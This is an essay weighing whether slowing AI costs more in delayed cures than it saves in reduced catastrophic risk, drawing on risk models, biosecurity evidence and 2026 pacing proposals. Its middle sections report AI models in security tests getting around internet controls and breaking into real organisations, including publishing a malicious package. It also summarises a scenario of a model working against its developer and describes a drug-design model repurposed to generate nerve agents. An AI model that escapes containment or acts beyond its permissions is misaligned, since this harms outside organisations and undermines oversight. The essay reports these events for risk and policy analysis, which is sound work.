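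### Is slowing AI the same as slowing technology?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the effects of speeding up or slowing down *all* technology together. They note that speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens, a form of differential technology development, may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technology together. The results so far suggest that AI is not speeding up everything equally, so their theorem does not directly apply to it.

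They also give an example in which going faster is disastrous. Suppose the hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x is a measure of how far safety lags behind. Safety improves with the calendar, whatever technology does:

x = (1 + t)^−2

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls fast enough that the total risk adds up to 2, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The functions are invented, so the 14% isn't a forecast, but they show that faster technological growth is dangerous when safety can't keep up.

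This seems true of some safety work. Legislatures, treaty negotiations and inspection agencies won't get ten times faster because research does. Other protective work, such as vaccine design, could speed up along with the rest of research. In the model, the case for speed is stronger when more protection comes from research than from institutions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is close to the best available, given how much the planner cares about the future. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model.

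### Faster science also brings the dangers forward

Critics of the order-of-arrival argument have a more direct reply, building on the tension between the first and fourth premises. They say the argument assumes that the other dangerous technologies would arrive on the same schedule whatever happened to AI.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists developments from 1925 to 2025, including penicillin, the structure of DNA, the atomic bomb and biological weapons. If AI fits the next century of progress into a decade, there is no obvious reason to expect only the beneficial developments to come early.

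Biology is the most worrying case. Today, even a leading scientist who wanted to kill everyone with a disease could not do it, because nobody knows enough. That may change as understanding improves. If AI delivered a hundred years of progress in ten, someone in 2036 might have the knowledge that would otherwise have arrived in 2126. An AI that refuses to help with weapons would make that knowledge harder to get, but people can sometimes get round the refusals. Much of the dangerous knowledge might also come from ordinary medical research, which the AI would have no reason to refuse.

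In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen expects that science will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin" if research continues under present institutions. Such a recipe would be a cheap and simple procedure that lets an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He also expects that superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery.

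Nielsen admits he can't prove this. His main evidence is that there have been such surprises before. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city. He has noticed that people who expect recipes for ruin tend to worry about existential risk, while those who don't tend to dismiss it. He suspects that training explains much of this difference, since physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of what might remain undiscovered in the physical world. That is plausible, but it means the disagreement rests on intuitions that nobody knows how to check.

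If the critics are right, the more AI speeds up biology, the more slowing AI would delay both cures and the most dangerous biological knowledge. Someone who expects enormous medical benefits from AI can't easily argue that biological weapons would advance just as fast without it.

The reply doesn't apply to dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, which slowing AI would not remove. Bostrom's argument still holds for these dangers, and each year of delay adds a year of exposure to them.

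### More danger, or the same danger sooner?

Faster discovery can bring a danger forward without making it larger. If each discovery carries a fixed risk (ζ = 1), a century's worth of discoveries carries the same total risk whether it takes a hundred years or ten. The critics need another reason to think that speed raises the total risk.

AI-run science might be safer per discovery, because machines could follow safety rules more reliably or work with fewer people in the laboratory. If AI made research ten times as fast and halved the risk of each discovery, the risk per year would be five times as high, but the total risk from a century's worth of discoveries would be halved. The total matters more if research itself produces the protection that ends the danger, whereas the risk per year matters more if protection depends on slow institutions.

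Suppose that dangerous biological knowledge is 100 years of ordinary research away, that a reliable defense is 120 years away, and that the risk during the gap between them is 1% a year. At the ordinary speed, the gap lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 18%. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the gap lasts two years and the total risk is about 2%. In this case the critics are wrong, because the speedup greatly reduces the risk.

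Suppose instead that the defense consists of measures like international inspections and large stockpiles, which take 50 years to set up however fast research goes. At the ordinary speed, the defense is ready 50 years before anyone needs it. If research goes ten times faster, the danger arrives in year 10 and the defense still arrives in year 50. The gap lasts 40 years, and the risk is about 33%. Real defenses would need both research and institutions, so the actual outcome is presumably between these cases.

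At today's hazard of 0.1% a year, dangers other than AI add 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 percentage point, over a ten-year delay. If AI instead raises this hazard tenfold, to 1% a year, for ten years before it protects anyone, the total for those years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The table gives the total for different increases in the hazard and different lengths of the dangerous period.

| AI multiplies the non-AI hazard by | For 1 year | For 3 years | For 10 years |
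|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

A delay postpones the dangerous period without necessarily removing it, so we can't conclude from the 9.6% and the 1% that delay is almost ten times safer. A world that waits ten years and then goes through the same ten dangerous years has a total risk of about 10.5%. Waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to make the dangerous period safer or shorter. To break even, they would only have to cut the period from ten years to nine, or the multiplier from ten to nine.

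If the alternative to fast AI is no AI at all, the ordinary hazard of 0.1% a year also adds up to 9.6% over about a hundred years. On these assumptions, AI that eventually provides full protection is safer in the very long run than no AI, provided that AI itself is not too dangerous and no other protection would have arrived within the century.

The risk a pause adds also depends on when it starts. A ten-year pause that starts before AI has raised the hazard adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. One that starts in the middle of the dangerous period adds nearly 10 points, because it holds the hazard at 1% a year for ten more years, with AI that is good enough to help an attacker but not good enough to protect anyone. So the fourth premise is a much stronger objection to a late pause than to an early one, unless the late pause also lowers the hazard, for example because governments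 use it to strengthen their defenses.

### What protection would require

Everything so far has assumed that a superintelligence would at some point make people safe from other technologies, but it is far from obvious how. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient AI can still do immense damage if it obeys the wrong person, and he mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. An AI that just does what its users ask gives no general protection, because some will ask for terrible things. Bostrom's argument works only if the AI stops other people from using dangerous technologies or gives everyone good defenses against them.

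In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy for anyone to make from common materials. Nobody could have undone the discovery, and a few murderous people among billions could have destroyed city after city.

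Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, some of them very destructive. One way out would be extremely effective policing and much stronger global government. Bostrom describes a version in which everyone wears a device that AI monitors around the clock. He doesn't recommend this without reservation, and he is aware that a tyrant could use the same system.

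AI doesn't have to take control of science, or of the world, to protect people from biological catastrophe, though some critics conclude that it does. Nielsen notes that whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends on the circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and it matters whether a missile shield is built before or after the missiles. Better vaccines and early detection could reduce the hazard without anyone watching what people do at home, and they could be worth having even if some risk remained.

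But Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. The only protection may be to prevent people from discovering or using them. How much control a protective AI would need therefore depends on how many such recipes exist, which nobody knows.

A short dangerous period would avoid much of the problem, and some people hope that AI will go from speeding up biology to protecting against its dangers within a year or so. In the table, shortening the period from ten years to one lowers the risk by 8.6 percentage points, from 9.6% to 1.0%. But people would also have nine fewer years to learn how to control a superintelligence. If McAleese's guess of one point per year is right, that would add about nine points to the risk from AI itself, which would cancel the gain. Both numbers are guesses, and AI might also speed up alignment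 research, but a faster transition would still leave less time to deal with the danger from AI.

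## Do the harms of faster research arrive before the benefits?

Even if AI eventually protects people from all the dangers it makes possible, the harms could come years before the protection and the cures. Critics of fast AI expect this partly because a cure has to pass trials and reach millions of people, while an attacker needs nobody's approval and may have to succeed only once. Laws, treaties and many defenses also take time to set up, however fast discoveries come. They also point to irreversibility, since extinction would permanently end the benefits that a delay would only postpone. These three claims have different weaknesses, so it helps to test them separately.

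### Attackers skip the trials

A treatment helps one patient each time it works, but a single successful attack can harm many people. If each attempt at an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, one attempt poses little risk, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

Attacks have bottlenecks too, though. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs a plan, materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 10% chance of managing each of these four steps, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI raises only the chance of a good plan, to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold, to 9 in 10,000. Even a guaranteed good plan would raise it only tenfold. If AI raises all four chances to 50%, the overall chance rises to 625 in 10,000. The added risk therefore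 depends heavily on which steps AI helps with.

Computer attacks have the fewest physical steps, so one would expect AI to cause harm there first. It did.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early case of deliberate misuse. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and succeeded in a few cases.

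In 2026, models also broke into outside systems when nobody had asked them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 May some of the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July, during cybersecurity tests, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, 54 days after the models first reached the internet. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. The break-in did not help the models, most of which already had the answer the test asked for. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

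Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations during security exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. In one case Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's automatic defenses removed it about an hour later.

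Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that judgment in September, after finding a fourth incident from January (Anthropic, 2026). It now considers the behavior misaligned, because the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and recklessly pursued their tasks. In a simulated repeat of the software library case, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

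Outside testers saw similar behavior. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and adds that an AI agent from Meta also escaped a test environment and entered a real organization's systems.

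These incidents are good evidence for the lag argument. Each of the Claude runs took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, while the clinical development of a drug takes about ten years. Anthropic did not detect the January break-in until August. But the damage was small, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models were running with fewer safeguards than the companies put on the models they sell. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth.

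### What defenders gained

The same skills help people repair software. After the break-in, OpenAI argued that such models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Although his company was the one breached, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

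The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, rather than releasing it to the public. Within weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

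Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By the May update, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used a related tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for anyone else.

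Some of the missing fixes were too recent to count in May, but the results were not much better a few months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public records after nearly five months. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its ledger listed only 202 as fixed, less than 1%. Its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Claude also rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same set. Garrity, who works for a security company, still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at this work and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing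 the details.

A simple model shows how AI could make software less safe at first and safer later. Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws and its maintainers find and fix 10 a week, so fixing them all takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Now suppose AI lets them find 100 a week but fix only 20. After 20 weeks they know about every flaw and have fixed 400, so 1,600 remain open to any attacker with a similar AI. After 100 weeks they have fixed them all, about two years earlier than without AI. If they could still fix only 10 a week, they would finish no sooner than before, and attackers would have years to find the same flaws.

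The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time, though AI can catch some of those before release. It also assumes that attackers get the AI as early as defenders do. Glasswing was meant to prevent that by giving defenders a head start, and in June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Such a head start is a kind of slowdown, since it holds an AI model back from the public while a few people use it for protection. It can't last long if other developers soon have similar models, as both Anthropic and OpenAI expect.

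### How much AI helps novices in biology

No attack with an AI-designed pathogen has occurred, so the evidence on harm in biology comes from tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In the company's own trial, people who used the model wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI made novices considerably more likely to write workable plans for difficult laboratory work.

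Writing a plan is only one step. To test practical skill, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to do standard virology tasks in a laboratory with or without AI. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible.

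These results fit the example in which AI improves the plan but leaves the other steps almost as hard as before. They are more than a year old, though, and models have improved a great deal since. Developers' assessments are also limited because a company that "cannot rule out" a danger has not shown that the danger exists. The results suggest that AI had not made biological attacks easy for novices by mid-2025. That may no longer be true with the models of late 2026, and it may never have been true for trained biologists, who already have the skills that the novices lacked.

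The laboratory steps that make it hard for novices to cause harm also slow the search for cures. Growing cells, for example, takes a malicious scientist as long as a well-meaning one. But the malicious scientist can skip clinical trials, which take up most of the time needed to develop a drug.

Once an outbreak began, the defense would also have some slow steps, such as testing a vaccine. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought recommend defenses that don't depend on knowing the disease in advance, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. But people have to manufacture and install these before an outbreak. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about small armed drones, which are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

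### A century of decisions in a decade

To show what adaptation would involve, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that every discovery made between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

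If everything sped up by the same factor, including thought and negotiation, history would follow the same path in less time. The danger comes from the things that don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this uneven speedup to a century with the usual amount of new technology in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The effect is easy to quantify if new dangers arrive at a steady rate:

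unanswered dangers = new dangers per year × years needed to answer each one

Suppose a serious new danger appears once every ten years, and governments need five years to agree on a response. The world is then exposed to an unanswered danger about half the time. If research goes ten times as fast, a new danger appears every year, and the world faces five unanswered dangers at once. If governments learn to respond twice as fast, the average falls to 2.5. They would have to respond in six months for the world to be exposed only half the time again.

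Some defenses work as fast as the attack, such as the software library's automatic removal of Claude's package. Governments can also hurry when they are frightened enough, as they did when they let covid vaccine trials overlap. But even then they kept to some of their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. That slowness delayed a benefit, and it would also delay protection against a new weapon. Treaties are even harder to speed up, because every government involved has to agree and each has its own elections and rivalries.

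MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly with some of this work, but they think that slow human thinking and institutional schedules will still limit how fast people make good decisions. They also point out that some dangers would arrive before AI was good enough to help with them. For example, a group that used AI to seize a country would then control the more advanced AI that might have been used to remove it.

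This is the best supported of the three asymmetries, because nothing in the record so far suggests that legislatures speed up when laboratories do. But it doesn't automatically justify slowing AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly decline to say that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. They want governments to prepare, for example by starting work on new institutions now. In the formula, halving the time a response takes does as much good as halving the rate of new dangers, without delaying any cures. The case for slowing down is strongest for dangers that nobody can prepare for, either because nobody has thought of them or because governments won't act until they see one.

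### What nobody can undo

The irreversibility argument usually leaves out that a delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Even a one-year delay could lead to millions of such deaths.

Extinction and delay differ mainly in how much is lost. Extinction would kill about as many people as die in 130 years at the current rate, and it would leave nobody to benefit from anything afterwards, whereas the survivors of a delay and their descendants would still get the cures.

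But most harms from AI, unlike extinction, can be at least partly repaired. The organizations that Claude and OpenAI's models broke into can fix their systems and change their passwords, even if they can't be sure of recovering every stolen file. The argument from irreversibility gives little reason to worry about harms like these. It applies to extinction and a few other outcomes, such as a dictatorship with an army of loyal machines that could never desert.

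A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this "permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. He suggests it could happen without anyone intending it. The people in charge might always be fairly healthy and not very old, so waiting a few more decades would suit them. By the time they were old, a new group would have taken over with its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world with many developers, but he worries more about an international body with the power to decide for everyone.

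Even a small chance that a pause lasts far longer than planned would matter. If a one-year pause has a 1% chance of lasting 100 years, the expected delay roughly doubles, to about two years. Long bans do happen. The United States, for example, went three decades without trials of strep A vaccines. But regulators eventually allowed those trials again, which is the best reason to think that the asymmetry still holds, because it shows that a later generation can lift a ban it regrets.

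### The dates side by side

The table puts the harms and benefits in order. Only the first three rows have already happened.

| When | What | Harm or benefit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | Espionage with AI against about thirty organizations | Harm | Anthropic's investigation |
| January to July 2026 | Models break into outside systems during tests | Harm | The companies' own reports |
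| By May 2026 | Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in Firefox | Benefit | Anthropic's update |
| March to September 2027 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Harm | Amodei's fear |
| About 2030 | Rentosertib reaches patients, if its trial succeeds | Benefit | Average trial times |
| 2031 to 2036 | Cures for most major diseases | Benefit | Amodei's forecast |

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also gave a date for the cures in that essay, and by his dates the danger comes 4 to 9.5 years before them.

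The comparison is slightly biased against the benefits. Amodei's first date is for what a swarm could do, which may never happen, while his second is for completing an enormous program of medical research that would help many patients before it was finished. Both dates are also only his forecasts. Still, he is much more optimistic about medicine than most people in the field, and if cures take longer than he expects, the gap will be longer.

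Bostrom reaches a similar view. He judges that if death rates change suddenly around the time AI reaches human level, before anyone has fully deployed it, they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialized AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, put large numbers of armed drones in the air, or raise the stakes between rival countries until they went to war. Medical breakthroughs could lower death rates, but only slowly. Other benefits would save few lives at first, because most people who die today die of medical causes, especially those related to age.

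Bostrom treats a more dangerous world as a reason to wait less before deploying human-level AI once it exists, because he compares the danger of deploying it with the danger of waiting. In his basic model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If safety research lowers the risk from deployment by 4 percentage points a year, waiting another year is roughly worth it. If the world becomes so dangerous that the yearly chance of death doubles to 5%, the same wait adds more risk than it removes. By the same logic, he would accept a much longer wait if medicine were about to make people live far longer without advanced AI.

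Bostrom's reasoning depends on successful deployment quickly lowering the death rate. That is plausible for threats like engineered diseases if the AI is well aligned and very capable. It is much less plausible if the new dangers come from the AI systems themselves, as they did in the break-ins of 2026, since deploying a stronger version could make those dangers worse. His point also applies only after human-level AI has arrived, so it doesn't count against an earlier slowdown that gives people time to prepare defenses. Even so, Bostrom finds that a pause of months or a few years at the end is often worthwhile.

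### Where harm comes first

The delay between harms and benefits is likely to be longest in biology and medicine. AI could give a skilled attacker useful knowledge years before the same knowledge led to an approved treatment, although most people would still lack the necessary materials and laboratory skill. Harms also arrive first with armed drones, as long as the drones are cheaper than the defenses against them. In software, harms arrive first where repairs are slow, as in volunteer projects with a long list of unfixed flaws or old equipment that nobody updates.

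The benefits arrive first where the defender controls the whole process. Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and send the repair to Firefox users without a trial. If it gets the AI before attackers do, it can finish before they know about the flaw. The benefits also arrive first in fields where the results are useful immediately and hard to turn into weapons. Weather forecasting is the clearest example, because a better forecast of a cyclone's path can save lives within days.

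## Can the benefits be kept while only the most dangerous AI is slowed?

The AI models that now help forecast the weather do nothing else, so nobody worries that they will break into a company's computers. The models that have done so were general ones. A possible compromise is therefore to slow or stop the most capable general AI and keep the narrow systems that help scientists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a strong version of this view. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. But they expect a superintelligence built in a rush to kill everyone. If they are right, rushing would not save the people who are dying today, because superintelligence, they say, "kills exactly the same people".

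Yudkowsky and Soares offer the sick three alternatives to superintelligence. Ordinary biomedical research, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, can continue. Narrow AI can speed that research up. And people who die too soon can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. The last alternative is by far the weakest, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, and the argument for it relies on the same very advanced AI arriving later.

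They also object that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. The few who have spoken up disagree with each other. Josh Cason thought the dying could not wait, while Emma Pierson, who has a high risk of cancer, would rather more powerful AI came later.

### Is narrow AI enough for medicine?

Some people who want faster AI reply that tools like AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents that can do many kinds of jobs. They argue that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners needed industries that medical research alone would not have created, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. By the same reasoning, better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse aging.

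This argument is persuasive for goals as ambitious as reversing aging, which may need industries that don't exist yet, but less so for the next ten years of medicine. Existing factories can make a new pill like rentosertib, and its main delays come from clinical trials. General AI could help with a trial's office work, such as finding suitable patients, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up.

The same people also argue that general agents are dangerous because they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing the benefit. This is partly true. A model that reads papers about liver disease doesn't need to be good at hacking, and ordinary safeguards would have stopped some of the break-ins of 2026. But an AI that could run a laboratory for a month would have to make plans, use tools and work around obstacles without supervision, and the same abilities make a model hard to control.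 The benefit therefore gets harder to separate from the danger as people hand over more of the research.

### Which kind of AI made the discoveries?

The table sorts eleven prominent results by the kind of system behind them.

| Result | Year | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | General |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2026 | General |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | General |
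| Formula for scattering particles | 2026 | General |
| 271 flaws found in Firefox | 2026 | General |
| Co-Scientist's drug proposals for leukemia | 2025 | General |
| European AI weather forecasts | 2025 | Narrow |
| Steadier mirrors at LIGO | 2025 | Narrow |
| Rentosertib's Phase IIa result | 2025 | Narrow |
| Zasocitinib's Phase III success | 2025 | Narrow, with physics simulations |
| MatterGen's crystal | 2025 | Narrow |

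General systems did best in mathematics, software and theory, and narrow systems where the result had to work in the physical world. The record in medicine so far supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the drugs closest to patients came from narrow AI.

But the drug results are poor evidence about the future. Insilico started work on rentosertib in about 2019, when no general model could do useful chemistry. A drug that a general model designed in 2026 would still be many years from patients, so the absence of one from the table is very weak evidence against general models. The dates of the results also favor general models, since five of the six general results are from 2026 and all five narrow ones are from 2025. Eleven results chosen because they are well known can't prove a trend, but the recent direction counts against expecting narrow tools to produce most of the benefits in the 2030s.

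General and narrow AI are also increasingly used together. For example, when Pierson's students have a general model write their code, that code may well include a narrow model. So a more practical compromise than keeping only narrow AI is that scientists could keep the existing general models too, and wait only for stronger ones.

### Narrow models can be dangerous too

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues ran with their company's narrow model, which designed drug molecules and penalized any that looked toxic. They changed the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. The team made none of them, and most people would have had serious difficulty making them.

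A more recent example is from 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Viruses of this kind could treat infections that resist antibiotics. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but someone else might add them back.

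To address this danger, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models (10^26). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Keeping narrow AI therefore leaves some danger of deliberate misuse. But it avoids most of the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a model that only writes DNA sequences cannot take over a computer network.

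### Speeding up protection

If narrow AI isn't always safe and general AI isn't always harmful, it may be better to sort technologies by what they do. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This approach, called differential technology development, aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, so it can help even if nobody can stop any of them permanently.

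Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as better containment does for a virus laboratory.
- Defensive technologies protect people from it, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide a similar benefit with less risk, as wind power does in place of coal.

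Narrow medical AI could be a substitute for general AI in this sense, provided that it delivers enough of the same cures.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on speeding things up. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* called for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, meaning faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtration and secure software. This avoids much of the argument over what to forbid, but he didn't think it would always be enough. A little over a year later, he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if it urgently needed more time.

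The AI Cyber Challenge shows how such a program can work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 and offered millions of dollars in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Rewarding repairs was sensible, since a tool that only finds flaws is just as useful to an attacker. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

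Some of the best protective work now depends on general AI. The finalists' systems relied on general language models from the big AI companies, so a ban on all general models would have taken away this defense too.

### What each proposal would take from science

The main proposals of 2026 differ greatly in how much they would hinder scientists. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, wouldn't hinder them yet, because it sets no limit on anyone. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, want governments and companies to have "the option to buy time". They say the world still lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The letter doesn't propose limits on AI in sciences other than AI research.

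In his September essay, Amodei goes further and asks companies to slow down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

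Amodei says his November essay takes "further steps" by outlining a law for frontier AI and describing what Anthropic is already doing. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes both. Under the proposed law, government or licensed testers could block a model's release or even its training, and companies could not train or deploy models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

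Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait on using a new model for research that makes future AI more capable. The wait applies only to that kind of research, so it doesn't stop anyone from using the model for biology on the first day. Safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

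The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly little. Amodei's first essay had reminded him of someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the comparison should have had the driver slowing only to 85, and that the driver should stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of the waits in the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

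One advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows progress proportionally more when progress is faster. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If self-improvement cuts the time to one month, the same wait adds nearly half. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most four generations a year, however clever its AI became. These figures assume that the wait stops all progress, but researchers could carry on with the previous model, so the real delays would be shorter.

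Two of Anthropic's other steps set scientists back more. The company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. Until then, a biologist outside the company has to use older models or a competitor's.

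The harm from the six-week delay depends on whether other companies also wait. If every company did, medicine would be set back about 17 days, leading to roughly 290,000 more deaths. This assumes that better AI would make medicine advance 1.7 times as fast and that AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths. A delay at one company does far less harm, because scientists can use other models.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes another kind of slowdown. In one of its two endings, the leading company finds evidence that its best internal model is working against it. The company shuts that model down, goes back to older ones, and trains new ones whose reasoning people can follow. The public keeps the models it already has, but the company gives up much of its lead, and scientists wait longer for the next big advance.

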